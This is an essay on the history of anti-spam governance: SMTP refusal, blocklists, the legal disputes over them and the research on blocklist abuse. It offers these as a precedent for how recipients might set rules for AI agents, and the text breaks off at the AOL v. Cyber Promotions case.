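# Anti-spam governance as a precedent for recipients setting rules for AI agents

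## How email delivery works and who can refuse a message

Anti-spam governance is the set of technical practices, private rules and laws that limit how bulk senders may email people who never asked to hear from them. It developed over about thirty years. Mail server operators and blocklist publishers wrote much of it, and legislatures added statutes. A blocklist is a list of network addresses and domains that a mail server can check before it accepts a message.

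An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as sending mail or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction. People and firms now get messages and requests from agents that others set running, much as they began to get bulk email from strangers in the 1990s. Whether they can discipline those agents the way mail operators disciplined bulk senders depends on how anti-spam governance works in detail, and especially on who has the power to refuse a message, which is seldom the person it is addressed to.

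### One delivery, step by step

Mail servers pass messages to one another with the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a set of short text commands and numbered replies that dates from 1982. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), an edition of the standard, gives an example in which Smith, at a site called Bar, sends one message to Jones, Green and Brown at a site called Foo.

Bar's server looks up which machine takes mail for Foo and connects to it. Foo's server replies with code 220, a greeting. Bar's server gives its own name with EHLO, then names the sender with MAIL, which carries the return address for error reports. It names each recipient with a separate RCPT. Foo's server replies 250 (accepted) for Jones and Brown, and 550 (refused) for Green, who has no mailbox there. Only after these replies does Bar's server ask to send the message itself, with DATA. Foo's server replies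 354, and Bar's server sends the text, ending with a line that contains only a full stop. Foo's server replies 250 again, and must now deliver the message or report that it could not.

The addresses in MAIL and RCPT make up the envelope. The From and To lines that Jones sees are part of the message text, and SMTP does not require them to match the envelope.

### Where the receiving server can refuse

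A code that begins with 2 means the server accepts. A code that begins with 4 means it refuses for now, so the sending server tries again later, and one that begins with 5 means it refuses permanently. Foo's server can send a refusal at any step before its final 250 code.

| Step | What the server knows by then | How it refuses | What it has spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection opens | The network address of the connecting machine | 554 in place of the greeting | One connection |
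| EHLO | Also the name that machine gives itself | 550 | A few lines of text |
| MAIL | Also the return address | 550 | A few lines of text |
| RCPT | Also each recipient | 550, for one recipient or for all | A few lines, and a check of each mailbox |
| End of the message text | Everything, including the content | A code beginning with 5 | Bandwidth for the whole message and the work of examining it |
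| After the final 250 | Everything | Too late | Storage, and responsibility for the message |

Refusing a message early uses few resources, but the server must decide with almost no information about the message. Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, a memo for the makers of mail server software, firmly recommended refusing mail during the SMTP dialogue. The receiving site then stores no copy of the refused message and has little or no responsibility to the sender, because the sending server still holds the message and has to handle the error. A mail operator in the mailing-list thread *Spam filtering bcps* said that early refusal also saves bandwidth, and reported rejecting most connections based on reputation.

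A server can refuse a message before its text arrives, but how reliable that refusal is depends on how hard the available facts are to fake. According to Lindberg, the name in the opening command (EHLO) and the return address are "easily and often forged". The recipient's address is correct, or at least the one the sender meant. The network address of the connecting machine is reliable because the two machines could hardly communicate without it, which is why so much anti-spam practice relies on network addresses. The EHLO name is still useful as a cross-check against the network address. Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, treat it as established practice that a server may refuse all mail from a machine whose EHLO name has no directory entry matching its network address.

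Lindberg also suggested temporary codes for most refusals. If an administrator makes a mistake in the rules, a permanent code bounces legitimate mail at once, while a temporary one leaves it queued on the sending machine until somebody finds the error. If the mail is spam, the queue fills the spammer's own disk. However, many domains list a backup server, and a sending machine that gets a temporary refusal from the main server will often try the backup, so the spam ends up on the backup operator's disk instead.

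Once a server has sent the final 250 reply accepting a message, it has only poor options for not delivering it. Klensin requires a server that cannot deliver a message to notify the return address, but spammers forge return addresses, so the notice may go to someone who sent nothing. The server can instead discard the message silently. Klensin concedes that operators do this but calls it "extremely dangerous", since email is of little use if people cannot count on a message either arriving or being returned.

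### Who decides for the recipient

A typical delivery today involves up to four parties. The sender is the person, firm or program that originates the message. The sender often uses a sending platform, a company that sends messages for many customers. The receiver is the organisation whose servers accept or refuse mail for its users. A receiver that serves the public is called a mailbox provider. The recipient is the person the message is for. In Klensin's example, Smith is the sender, Foo is the receiver, Jones and Brown are recipients, and there is no platform.

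Sending platforms complicate refusal because they send mail for many customers from shared network addresses. A receiver that refuses one of these addresses refuses every customer who sends from it. AWS's *Amazon SES pricing*, the price list for Amazon's sending platform, includes an option called "tenants", which separates the reputations of senders within one account so that one sender's bad reputation does not affect the others.

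A receiving server can refuse mail for almost any reason. Klensin (2008) allows refusal "for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to the site". The revised *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025) keeps that sentence and the accompanying warning that email will no longer reach everyone if sites take excessive advantage of this right. SMTP has no step for asking the person a message is addressed to whether they want it.

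The receiving server, Foo, decides whether to refuse a message instead of Jones partly because of how delivery works. The sending and receiving servers finish the exchange in seconds, and Jones may be asleep. Foo's reply after the message text also covers every recipient at once, so Foo cannot use it to refuse the text for Jones and accept it for Brown. It has to accept the message and apply their preferences afterwards.

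The other reason is that recipients acting alone could do little about spam. *DON'T SPEW* (Hambridge and Lunde, 1999), a guide for users and administrators, advised people not to reply to spammers, because a reply confirms that the address works. It reported tests in which people sent "remove" requests for accounts that had never been used anywhere else. In over 80% of cases, a deluge of unsolicited mail followed, usually from senders other than the one that received the request. The guide recommended asking whether one's provider could block the mail at its own machines instead. Size helps a provider do this well. *The Economics of Spam*, a working paper by the economists Reiley and Rao, argues that economies of scale in spam prevention helped to concentrate email provision among a few companies.

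A receiver's interests are close to its users' interests but not identical. *Spam filtering bcps* describes an administrator who sees a large webmail provider's name forged into spam, misreads the headers and blocks the provider. The users then stop getting mail from friends and relatives. A false positive is a wanted message or legitimate sender that a receiver wrongly treats as spam. It mostly harms the sender and the recipient, neither of whom made the decision. If the receiver rejects the message with a 550 error, the sender at least learns that it wasn't delivered.

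### Two definitions of spam

Blocklist operators define spam as unsolicited bulk email. Spamhaus, which publishes one of the most widely used blocklists, counts a message as spam only if it is both sent without the recipient's verifiable permission and part of a larger set of messages with substantively identical content. Statutes such as the American CAN-SPAM Act often target unsolicited commercial email instead.

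If a church copies a million addresses off the web and mails them all the same invitation to a prayer meeting, it has sent unsolicited bulk email, because nobody asked for the message and everyone got the same text. The message sells nothing, so it is not unsolicited commercial email, and a statute that covers only commercial email does not apply to it. It still puts the same load on mail servers as an advertisement sent to the same addresses.

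Spamhaus holds that spam is about "consent, not content". *The working definition of spam*, a page on a University of Oregon site, adds that ignoring content is tactically useful because it deflects the criticism that people who block spam are suppressing free expression.

The bulk test lets some unwelcome mail through. Spamhaus considers a single unsolicited sales enquiry normal email, and its more technical definition of spam requires that the recipient's identity and context be irrelevant because the message would suit many other people equally well. That was a good test before AI agents made it practical to write a separate letter to each of a million strangers.

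Many large mailbox providers instead define spam as "mail our users complain about", according to a post on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure. This lets them avoid arguing with senders over who gave permission. It is also the only one of these definitions that gives recipients a direct say, though they can complain only after receiving the mail.

### Who pays for a million messages

Amazon Web Services lists prices of $100 to $160 for sending a million plain messages on its cheapest options. The price has changed little since 1999, when Hambridge and Lunde put bulk email at about a hundredth of a cent per address, or $100 per million. They put commercial paper mail at about $1 per piece, or $1 million for the same mailing.

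If each of the million recipients spends five seconds identifying and deleting the message, together they lose about 1,390 hours. At $25 an hour, that time is worth roughly $34,700, nearly 350 times the $100 that the sender paid. Even at one second each, they lose about $6,900 worth of time. Each recipient loses less than three and a half cents, so none of them has much reason to act. The sender breaks even if one recipient in the million buys something that yields $100 in profit.

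This is cost-shifting, because the sender chooses how much mail to send and other people, including receivers, pay for most of it. Lindberg calculated that one 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 users of the same provider took up 100 megabytes, a fortieth of the capacity of the best disk then on sale. Because email was so cheap to send, hardly any bulk emailers bothered to buy good address lists or remove dead entries. Hambridge and Lunde observed that companies that mail on paper do both, even though good lists cost extra, because every wasted envelope costs them money.

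*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012), the published version of the working paper, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, a ratio of about 100 to 1. The total depends heavily on how long users are assumed to spend on each spam that gets past the filters. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) objected that the calculation allowed five seconds, valued at $25 an hour, when a quick survey of other people suggested about one second. That change alone would cut the users' share of the cost from $14 billion to $2.8 billion. If the remaining costs stand, the ratio is still around 40 to 1, so spam would still cost firms and consumers far more than it brings in.

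### Postel's proposal of 1975

The idea that a receiving machine should be able to refuse messages is older than SMTP. Jon Postel, who later wrote the first SMTP standard, raised it in *On the Junk Mail Problem* (1975), a one-page memo numbered RFC 706 in the series network engineers used to circulate proposals. The memo concerned the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, where each site's computer, or host, reached the network through a switching machine called an IMP. A host could not refuse messages selectively. It had to read all of them, so one malfunctioning machine elsewhere could use up its processor time.

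Postel wanted a host to be able to decline messages from sources it believed were misbehaving or "simply annoying". The host would tell its IMP to refuse a named source, and the IMP would discard that source's messages and return a notice of refusal. A host could count unwanted messages per source over time, refuse a source once its count passed a threshold, and lift the refusal later. Postel left open whether the receiving site's IMP or the source's IMP should keep the list of refusals, though only the second option would stop the unwanted traffic from crossing the network.

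In his 2008 CircleID article *The Root of All Email*, J.D. Falk read RFC 706 as a prediction of local blocklists and rate limits, some twenty years before email systems regularly needed either. Brett Watson objected in the comments that the memo's messages are network packets, not email, and that it foreshadows firewalls more than blocklists. Falk agreed, but thought Postel might as well have been describing email.

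Watson is right about the text, since the word "mail" occurs in the memo's title but not in its body. Word to the Wise's *Email History through RFCs* describes the memo as a way to reject sources of unwanted email, which goes beyond what Postel wrote. The same history cites an earlier warning about mail, in a 1971 mailbox protocol which noted that somebody could flood a site's printer with garbage and proposed leaving safeguards to each site. Still, email operators eventually built something very like Postel's design, with a count for each source and refusal past a threshold. In both the memo and SMTP, the host does the refusing, and its users are involved only as people who lose service.

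### AI agents as senders

A bulk mailer in the 1990s chose the list, wrote the text and started the program. An AI agent can do all of this for its principal, the person or firm it acts for. The principal may have asked for nothing more specific than new customers. A counterparty is anyone else the agent deals with, such as a stranger who receives its message or a shop whose website it searches.

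An agent's principal can give it new instructions or stop using it. A counterparty can only refuse to deal with the agent, if it has the means to. A shop that runs its own website can block an agent itself, while a person with a mailbox at a large provider mostly depends on the provider to do so. Can recipients set terms for automated senders they did not choose, and if so, will the recipients set them or will the companies that run the servers?

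## Volunteer blocklists and the dispute over their authority, 1994 to 2013

In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, a married couple who practised law, advertised on thousands of Usenet newsgroups. They were selling help with the "green card lottery", through which the United States gives out some of its residence permits. Techdirt describes Usenet as a decentralised discussion system, something like an early Reddit. Readers connected to one of many independent servers, which passed postings on to one another.

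People usually posted a notice for several newsgroups once, addressed to all of them, so that someone who read several of the groups saw it only once. According to travelinlibrarian.info's *Throwback Thursday* (2025), Canter and Siegel posted a separate copy to each group, so readers saw the advertisement again in every group they opened. So many people complained to the couple's internet provider, Internet Direct, that its mail servers crashed repeatedly for two days, and the provider closed the account. Its other customers presumably had trouble getting their mail during the crashes.

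In June 1994 the couple advertised again, in 1,000 newsgroups. Arnt Gulbrandsen responded with a "cancelbot", a program that searched Usenet for their postings and deleted them within minutes. Usenet let authors withdraw their postings by sending a cancel message, but servers could not reliably check that the sender was the author. One volunteer could therefore remove a posting across the network, even for readers who might have wanted to see it, without asking the people who ran the servers.

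Email has no cancel message. Once a receiver accepts an email, it is stored on the receiver's own disk, where an outsider can't delete it. Volunteers who wanted to fight bulk email therefore had to persuade receivers, one at a time, to refuse it. Blocklist operators could defend themselves by pointing out that nobody had to use their lists, which cancelbot operators could never do. Most of the argument about blocklists since then has been about how strong that defence is.

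### The Realtime Blackhole List

Paul Vixie and Dave Rand started the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL) in 1997. Their organisation, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), was a Californian non-profit company. Internet providers that trusted its judgement could set their servers to drop mail from the addresses it listed. In *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace*, David Post, a law professor at Temple University, called this a kind of group boycott.

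"Boycott" is the right word, because the RBL covered many machines whose owners had never sent any spam. According to *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000), MAPS listed networks that provided "spam support services", such as hosting a web page that bulk emails pointed to or forwarding mail for a bulk mailer, and networks with open relays, which are mail servers that pass on messages from anybody to anybody. Bulk mailers used open relays to hide where their mail came from. MAPS used the loss of mail to pressure the owners of these machines to run them differently.

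*The Spam Problem* (Jacob 2002) traces lists of open relays to the habits of individual mail administrators. An administrator who noticed spam arriving through a relay would try to send a test message through it. If the message came back, the relay was open. The administrator sometimes wrote to the owner to ask for a repair, and blocked the machine if the owner refused or did not reply. Administrators then swapped their lists, and eventually somebody automated the exchange. When a person reported an address, the system tested it, and every subscribing server then refused its mail. Some lists removed the address once the owner had closed the relay. The RBL had similar steps of nomination, notice, listing and removal, but relied on its maintainers' judgement instead of a mechanical test.

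In Jacob's account, owners no longer get a letter once the process becomes automatic. Owners only sometimes found out that other people were refusing their mail.

By 2003 there were hundreds of blocklists. *Technical responses to spam* (2003), by the consultancy Taughannock Networks, pointed out that anyone with a permanent internet connection and an old PC could run one, though rarely more than a dozen had enough users for their targets to notice. The survey sorted the lists by how addresses were added to them.

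| Kind of list | How an address gets onto it | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | It fails a repeatable test, such as relaying a stranger's mail, or it writes to a trap address that gets no legitimate mail | Lists of open relays | Legitimate mail through the same machine stops too |
| Shared reports | Enough users report spam from it | SpamCop | Little quality control, so frequent false positives |
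| Opinion | The maintainers decide that it belongs there | The RBL, the Spamhaus Block List, SPEWS | Everything depends on the maintainers' care |

A blocklist can put pressure on the owner of a listed machine only if many receivers use the list. A former MAPS employee wrote on the blog Spam Resource in 2001 that so many organisations had been using the RBL for free that they strained its resources, and that MAPS had begun to require payment or at least a signed contract. The employee expected that fewer organisations would then use the RBL, which would give the owners of listed machines less reason to change their behaviour, and doubted that anything like the RBL could last.

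### One lookup, step by step

Suppose that Bar's mail server, at the network address 192.0.2.44, connects to Foo's, and that Foo's administrator uses Spamhaus's main list. *HADES Attack*, a 2025 study of blocklist security by Li, Lu and colleagues, describes the lookup that follows. The lookup uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to find the network address that belongs to a name.

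1. As soon as the connection opens, Foo's server notes the address of the connecting machine, 192.0.2.44.
2. It reverses the order of the four numbers and adds the list's own domain, which gives 44.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org. Domain names put the most general part last and network addresses put it first, so the reversal makes them run the same way.
3. It asks the DNS for the address that belongs to this name, as a browser would for a website.
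4. If Bar's machine is not on the list, the reply is that no such name exists, and the delivery goes on.
5. If Bar's machine is on the list, the reply is an address beginning with 127, a range that never belongs to a machine on the public internet. The last number is a code for the reason. On this list, 127.0.0.2 means a source of spam and 127.0.0.4 means a machine infected with malware.
6. Foo's server refuses the message with a 550 reply, which often names the list, or accepts it and marks it for closer filtering. Matt Stith of Spamhaus, in APNIC's *DNSBLs for email filtering* (2020), says that this choice belongs to whoever runs the receiving server.

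Operators call a list of this kind a DNSBL. Some lists hold domain names instead of network addresses, and the server looks up the sender's domain the same way but without reversing it. Others hold hashes, short codes computed from a malicious file or an email address, which a filter can compare with what it finds in a message.

Foo's server receives a code number but no evidence for the listing. It cannot distinguish a careful listing from a careless one, and it treats any reply in the expected range as a reason to refuse the mail. The DNSBL specification provides a modest safeguard by requiring every list of network addresses to include the test entry 127.0.0.2 and exclude 127.0.0.1. An administrator can check these two addresses to see whether a list has stopped working or started listing everything.

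### Vigilantes or activists

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, objected to the RBL in *The Spam Wars* (1998), a column in the Industry Standard. He predicted a war between "spam vigilantes" and the internet providers that would resist them. He complained that the RBL's maintainers were settling basic questions about how the network would work, which he thought people should decide together, somewhere they could dissent without being punished. He admitted that no such place existed online and that he did not know what could replace the vigilantes.

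In eWeek's *A Bounty on Spammers* (2002), he called the people who ran the lists well-meaning, but he expected other private enforcers to join them soon. Howard Berman, a congressman from California, had introduced a bill to let record companies and other copyright holders act against copying themselves. Anyone who defends blocklists by arguing that private parties may enforce their own rules has to explain why that argument would not also cover the record companies.

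Post's 2000 review of Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* sets out the longer argument behind the column. Law, markets and social norms all regulate what people do, and so does architecture, meaning the physical or technical design of a place. Online, the architecture is software. Software can enforce a rule far more completely than a court can, so whoever writes the software is in effect making law. Choosing a design also means choosing between values, such as privacy and traceability, and Lessig holds that such choices belong to politics.

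Post accepted all of this except the last step. He compared software to the English language, whose grammar and vocabulary also embed values and constrain everyone who uses them. Nobody thinks a legislature should decide how English develops. It changes through many uncoerced choices by individuals and groups, and Post thought network policy could develop the same way. He noted that one could as easily call the MAPS "vigilantes" activists. He also doubted Lessig's assumption that commerce pushes everyone towards a single design, and expected the market to keep supplying several for people to choose among. Post took Lessig's alternative, collective action, to mean coercion, and he wanted to know what would limit it.

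The comparison with English is weaker than it looks, because a person who refuses to adopt a new word doesn't prevent two other people from using it with each other. A receiver that adopts a blocklist cuts off mail between people who may never have heard of the list. In Post's own hypothetical example, Temple University subscribes to the RBL, and MAPS lists an internet provider called XYZ. Temple's servers then delete all mail between Post and Jane Doe at XYZ. Temple chose freely to subscribe, but neither Post nor Doe chose to have their mail deleted.

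In *Cyberspace Self-Governance*, Neil Netanel (2000), a law professor at the University of Texas, attacked the broader idea that people online could govern themselves better than democratic states could. He thought the only serious basis for that idea was the freedom to leave, which is supposed to make even autocratic rules acceptable because anyone who dislikes them can go elsewhere. Netanel replied that leaving a community, and finding or building another, can be much harder than defenders of this argument assume. People who cannot easily leave need protection from rules that override the community's own, and he thought only a democratic state was likely to enforce such rules well. He also argued that letting people choose between communities' rules does nothing to stop those communities from suppressing minority views or harming outsiders. He did not want the state to intervene every time,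 since intervention can itself damage speech and association.

Spam was not Netanel's main subject, but the ability to exit is a good test of the defence of blocklists. An administrator who dislikes a list can stop using it by changing a line in a configuration file, while a listed sender can escape it only by satisfying the maintainers or moving to a different address.

David Johnson, Susan Crawford and John Palfrey made the fullest case for leaving spam control to receivers in *The Accountable Net*, a 2004 working paper. *The Accountable Net* argues that people offline need a state with a monopoly on force because a strong attacker can overpower a weak defender, but incoming data can't overpower a server that refuses to accept it. Every exchange of data therefore needs the consent of both sides, and people online can keep order by choosing whom to connect with. Palfrey (2004) presented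 this case to a meeting of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, in *Submission to the Workshop on Internet Governance*.

The three writers compared this with giving a single authority power over every server. Such an authority could stop spam easily, but it might also ban criticism of itself, and nobody could leave the internet to escape it. They thought an elected authority could in theory govern the network, but that decentralised choice would produce rules that suited more people. Decentralised choice would require users and providers to accept connections only from sources that had proved their identity and earned some trust, instead of accepting everything and filtering out the bad. The writers conceded that this conflicts with the internet's original aim of letting anyone reach anyone, but they counted on people's need for contact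 to limit the damage.

The paper is inconsistent about who does the "choosing". Sometimes it means individuals, and sometimes the providers and employers to which they delegate. It accepts in a footnote that providers must be able to cut off dangerous sources without asking their users, and that it may be unwise for them to disclose what their filters check, but it maintains that users should remain ultimately in charge. It's hard to see how users could supervise decisions that providers make without their permission and do not explain.

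### Whose choice it was

The former MAPS employee argued on Spam Resource that using the RBL was voluntary. MAPS could not intervene between two networks unless it was "invited to assist", and every server that used the RBL did so because somebody had configured it that way. This is true, and it answers the charge that MAPS interfered with other people's mail by force. The writer conceded, however, that administrators often followed the list without reviewing individual listings.

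Jacob had used blocklists himself and admitted that he had given little thought to who ran them. He believed that most organisations with a blocklist never told their users that they were filtering mail. Home users who found out could move to another provider, though this meant changing their email address, while employees had to accept whatever the office administrator had chosen. Neither group could ask for an exception for a single correspondent, because blocklists ordinarily didn't allow for individual preferences. Jacob compared the experience to discovering that an unknown organisation has been stopping some of your incoming phone calls.

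Some administrators did not know what they had agreed to block. Jacob cites a report that MAPS listed 1,500 addresses belonging to a Californian internet provider because the provider hosted sites that sold bulk-mailing software. The provider had an anti-spam policy and apparently enforced it. Many of the list's users thought it covered only open relays.

Jacob's own server had never sent spam, and he knew its users personally. It was still blocked, because a blocklist had listed the entire block of addresses his provider had assigned around it. Neither he nor his correspondents had chosen the list. He also thought blocklists were bound to be harder on small networks. An operator who listed AOL would block so much wanted mail that administrators would stop using the list, so the biggest providers were nearly immune.

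Post's argument relies on there being many lists to choose from, and in 2000 he could name several rivals to MAPS. Li and colleagues later measured which lists mail servers used by studying 190 million bounce messages (the notices a sender gets when a delivery fails) that the Chinese email company Coremail received between June 2022 and September 2023. Many bounce messages name the blocklist responsible. The researchers found 307,244 domains whose servers used at least one list. Over 90% of these domains used Spamhaus, and about 95% relied on a single list. The true number of domains using blocklists must be higher, since some servers do not say which list they use.

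Even these figures overstate how many people chose a blocklist. About 186,000 of the domains, roughly 60%, had their mail hosted at Microsoft's outlook.com. The firms and schools behind those domains got a blocklist as part of the email service they bought from Microsoft, without each comparing the alternatives.

So the defence holds for an administrator who can drop a list that performs badly. The risk of being dropped gives list operators a reason to avoid mistakes that administrators will notice, but much less reason to avoid mistakes that affect a few small senders, or recipients who don't know that they are missing mail.

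### Pressure through the neighbours

When a source of spam persisted, the anonymous maintainers of SPEWS widened the listing to the addresses around it. If a list covers only the address a spammer uses, the spammer's provider can keep the customer and supply a new address. The maintainers did not always document their decisions, so Taughannock Networks could only presume that the aim was to put pressure on the provider. The provider's other customers would have their mail refused and would complain or leave, until keeping the spammer cost the provider more than he paid.

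Blocking a provider's other customers to put pressure on it probably got some providers' attention, and it is hard to think of another private penalty that would have. But those customers had no part in the dispute. The Spamhaus Block List took care to avoid such collateral damage, and Taughannock believed it was the most widely used DNSBL in the world by then, so receivers evidently did not need the harsher method to find a list useful.

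Cohn and Newitz (2004), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, compared blocking senders who share a provider with a spammer to boycotting a shop because its telephone company also serves someone you dislike. Their main concern was noncommercial mailing lists. MoveOn, a progressive political group, sent alerts to people who had asked for them, and large internet providers regularly blocked the alerts as spam. MoveOn's staff often took days or weeks to discover this, and an alert urging people to write to their representative before a vote is useless once the vote is over. In an informal survey in 2003, list owners from the parents of Berkeley high school students to the security writer Bruce Schneier reported similar problems.

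Content filters and the providers' own rules stopped much of this mail, so blocklists were not responsible for all of the losses. The evidence is also anecdotal, so it shows that wanted political mail went missing but not how often. Researchers measured blocklists' error rates separately, and those results are part of the history of filtering.

One of EFF's cases directly concerns a blocklist built on reports, which people can abuse by making false ones. Declan McCullagh, a journalist who ran a mailing list called Politech, reported a suspected spammer to Yahoo. The suspect apparently retaliated by reporting McCullagh to SpamCop, which listed him without checking the source of the report. McCullagh had trouble getting the listing removed, and SpamCop wrongly listed him twice more.

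EFF asked for blocking that recipients could control and that was open enough for senders and recipients to find out promptly when and why mail was blocked. Cohn and Newitz noted that blocking services had no specific legal duty to provide due process. Some services took two weeks or more to remove a sender from their lists, and others reportedly had no removal procedure.

### Attacks on the lists

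The history of the blocklists counts against the argument in *The Accountable Net* that digital force could not overwhelm a digital defence. A server can refuse each unwanted message, but an attacker can still send so much junk traffic that the server has no capacity for anything else. The paper mentioned such attacks among the problems to be solved but did not acknowledge that they weaken its premise.

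In August 2003 the operator of Osirusoft, a popular blocklist, gave up after a long attack of this kind. He shut the list down by making it return a listing for every address on the internet. Servers that still consulted it refused all mail, as they were configured to do, until someone changed the settings. Their administrators had freely chosen to let Osirusoft's operator decide which addresses to block, but had then stopped monitoring how he did it.

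Spamhaus had more resources. In March 2013 attackers took its website offline with one of the largest floods of traffic recorded up to then. They produced much of it by bouncing requests off badly configured DNS servers whose owners had no part in the dispute, much as spammers had once sent mail through other people's open relays. Spamhaus survived with the help of a company that specialised in absorbing such floods. By 2013, keeping an important blocklist running took far more than the old PC with which a volunteer could have started one in 2003.

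### e360 Insight v. Spamhaus

A sender that objected to its listing could also go to court. Spamhaus had repeatedly listed addresses linked to e360 Insight, an email marketing firm in Chicago run by David Linhardt. In 2006 e360 sued Spamhaus in Illinois for defamation and for interfering with its contracts and prospective business.

Spamhaus, which is based in Britain, got legal advice that CircleID called dreadful. Its lawyers withdrew in the middle of a hearing, and with nobody left to oppose the claim, the judge gave e360 the default judgment it had asked for. According to the district court's later opinion in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, Linhardt valued lost future work with prospective customers at $9,250,000 and added it to $2,465,000 in other claimed losses. The court awarded the total of $11,715,000 without challenge.

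Spamhaus then returned to contest the case. In 2007 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected its argument that an Illinois court had no authority over it. The appeals court upheld the default judgment on liability but threw out the damages and sent the case back. This time Spamhaus contested the figures, and the district court awarded $27,002. e360 had gone out of business by the time the Seventh Circuit threw out that award too, in *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), and ordered the lower court to enter judgment for three dollars, one for each of e360's claims.

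Spamhaus (2011) announced this as a victory, and financially it was. But the case did not decide whether Spamhaus had been entitled to list e360. Spamhaus lost on liability because it had failed to defend itself, and the later rulings were about how much money e360 could prove it had lost. The case therefore did not help resolve the disagreement between Lessig and Post. American courts dealt more fully with a separate question, the receiver's own legal right to refuse mail.

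The case also suggests that the courts are a weak remedy for mistakes. It took five years, and the plaintiff was a business that could claim lost revenue. A hobbyist whose server is blocked because it sits next to a spammer's, or a parents' association whose newsletter disappears, is harmed but can prove almost no damages, so hardly anyone in that position would sue.

### Operating standards

Some people who worked on blocklists tried to answer the complaints by writing down how to run a list responsibly. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) describes accepted good practice for those who run public lists and those who use them. It was published as RFC 6471, in the same series as Postel's memo.

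According to Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012), the RFC says that operators should make their criteria for listing and delisting easy to find and respond quickly to removal requests, and that administrators should avoid lists that charge for removal. These rules deal with several of EFF's complaints. An operator who earns money from removals has a motive to list more addresses, and one who keeps the criteria secret can't be held to them.

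Compliance with the memo is voluntary. It has "informational" status, so it is not a formal internet standard, and the only penalty for a bad operator is that administrators may stop using the list. Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on whether that penalty works. Of the 29 list providers they studied, three charged for early removal, sometimes as much as $500. One of the three, Uceprotect, also lists entire blocks of addresses and even whole networks, as SPEWS did, so its listings can include spammers' neighbours. It was the third most used provider in the sample, but only about 1% of the domains used it, compared with more than 90% for Spamhaus, which offers free removal. Administrators had mostly avoided the operators the memo warned about, though the data do not show that the memo was the reason.

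Removal could still be difficult with other blocklist providers. One offered no way to request it. Another accepted requests only from the listed address itself, so a customer who shared a hosting company's mail server could not make one. A third would remove an address only if it did not appear on any of 14 other popular lists.

### Blocklists today

Most blocklists have disappeared. Li and colleagues collected the names of 946 lists from public websites and found that only 126 were active and passed basic technical tests. SORBS, the fifth most used provider in their data, closed in 2024. The remaining lists still strongly affect mail delivery. Of the hundred domains that received the most mail from Coremail's customers, 53 used a blocklist, and all 53 used Spamhaus. When the researchers sent mail from a listed address to 15 popular email services, seven refused more than 99% of it.

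Administrators once tested relays for blocklists by hand, but in 2020 Stith reported that Spamhaus analysed 9 billion mail connections and assessed 3 million domains every day, using machine learning as well as human researchers. He wrote that list operators should consult the industry, "both senders and receivers", when forming their policies, but he did not include individual recipients in that description.

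Li and colleagues also found that an attacker can get an innocent sender listed by identifying spamtraps and arranging for the sender to write to them. A spamtrap is an address that belongs to no real person and that the list operator leaves where only spammers are likely to collect it, so anyone who writes to it looks like a spammer. Traps tend to be recognizable because they accept mail for users who don't exist and never send any. From this behaviour and the traps' DNS records, the researchers identified 140,449 domains that led to Spamhaus's traps.

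An attacker with an account at the victim's email provider can write to the traps through the provider's own servers, without breaking into anything. An outsider can subscribe to a company's newsletter from a domain they control, confirm the subscription, and then redirect the domain's mail to a trap, so that the company keeps sending mail to it. Some traps accept mail with a forged sender domain, which lets an attacker damage a domain's reputation without involving its owner.

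The researchers tried this on their own servers and got them onto the lists of 14 of the 29 providers. Spamhaus listed one server within three minutes, after three messages, and kept it listed for a week. They did not test it on real companies, and a large provider that spreads its mail over many servers would be harder to hurt, but about half of the leading domains they examined used fewer than 20. Up to 77% of the outgoing servers of leading domains had been on a blocklist at some point, so the big providers are less immune than Jacob supposed. Four companies that manage 51 top-level domains delete a domain name when it appears on certain lists, so the victim loses its website as well as its mail.

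Ordinary users can also send mail to spam traps by accident, without any attacker involved, because many trap domains are misspellings of popular ones, such as hotmial.com. Over 15 months, Coremail's customers tried to send 187,990 messages to Spamhaus's traps, many of them presumably because they mistyped a friend's address.

The researchers reported the problem to all 14 providers. Five acknowledged it, and one said it was willing to fix it. The others were reluctant because of the cost.

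## Court rulings and anti-spam laws since 1996

American law on refusing unwanted messages began with paper mail. In 1967 Congress gave householders a way to stop advertisements they found sexually provocative, after annual complaints about such mail rose from 50,000 to 250,000. A householder who received one could notify the Postmaster General, who had to order the sender to stop mailing them and remove their name from its lists. Mail-order companies argued that the law violated their freedom of speech, and their case, Rowan v. Post Office, reached the Supreme Court in 1970.

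Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, read the statute broadly. An order covered everything the sender might mail to that address in future, and the householder alone judged what was provocative, so a person could use the law to stop even a dry goods catalogue. This kept the government out of the decision. A postal official who had to judge whether a catalogue was provocative would have been censoring the mail, and Congress had rewritten an earlier draft of the law to avoid that. Burger admitted that the rule would keep some worthwhile ideas from people, but held that a mailer's right to communicate "must stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee".

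The sender also had some protection. The first order carried no penalty. If the sender was still mailing the person more than 30 days later, the Postmaster General could seek a court order, but the sender could get a hearing first and a second one in court. The carrier followed the recipient's decision, whereas in the first email cases, 26 years later, the carrier made the decision itself.

### AOL and CompuServe against Cyber Promotions

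Cyber Promotions, an advertising agency in Philadelphia, sent bulk email to the members of America Online (AOL), an online service with about six million subscribers. AOL complained that the mail came to millions of messages a day and overloaded its servers. According to Cyber, AOL retaliated by altering the return path of messages that Cyber had sent to nonexistent AOL addresses and sending them in bulk to Cyber's internet providers, two of which then dropped Cyber.

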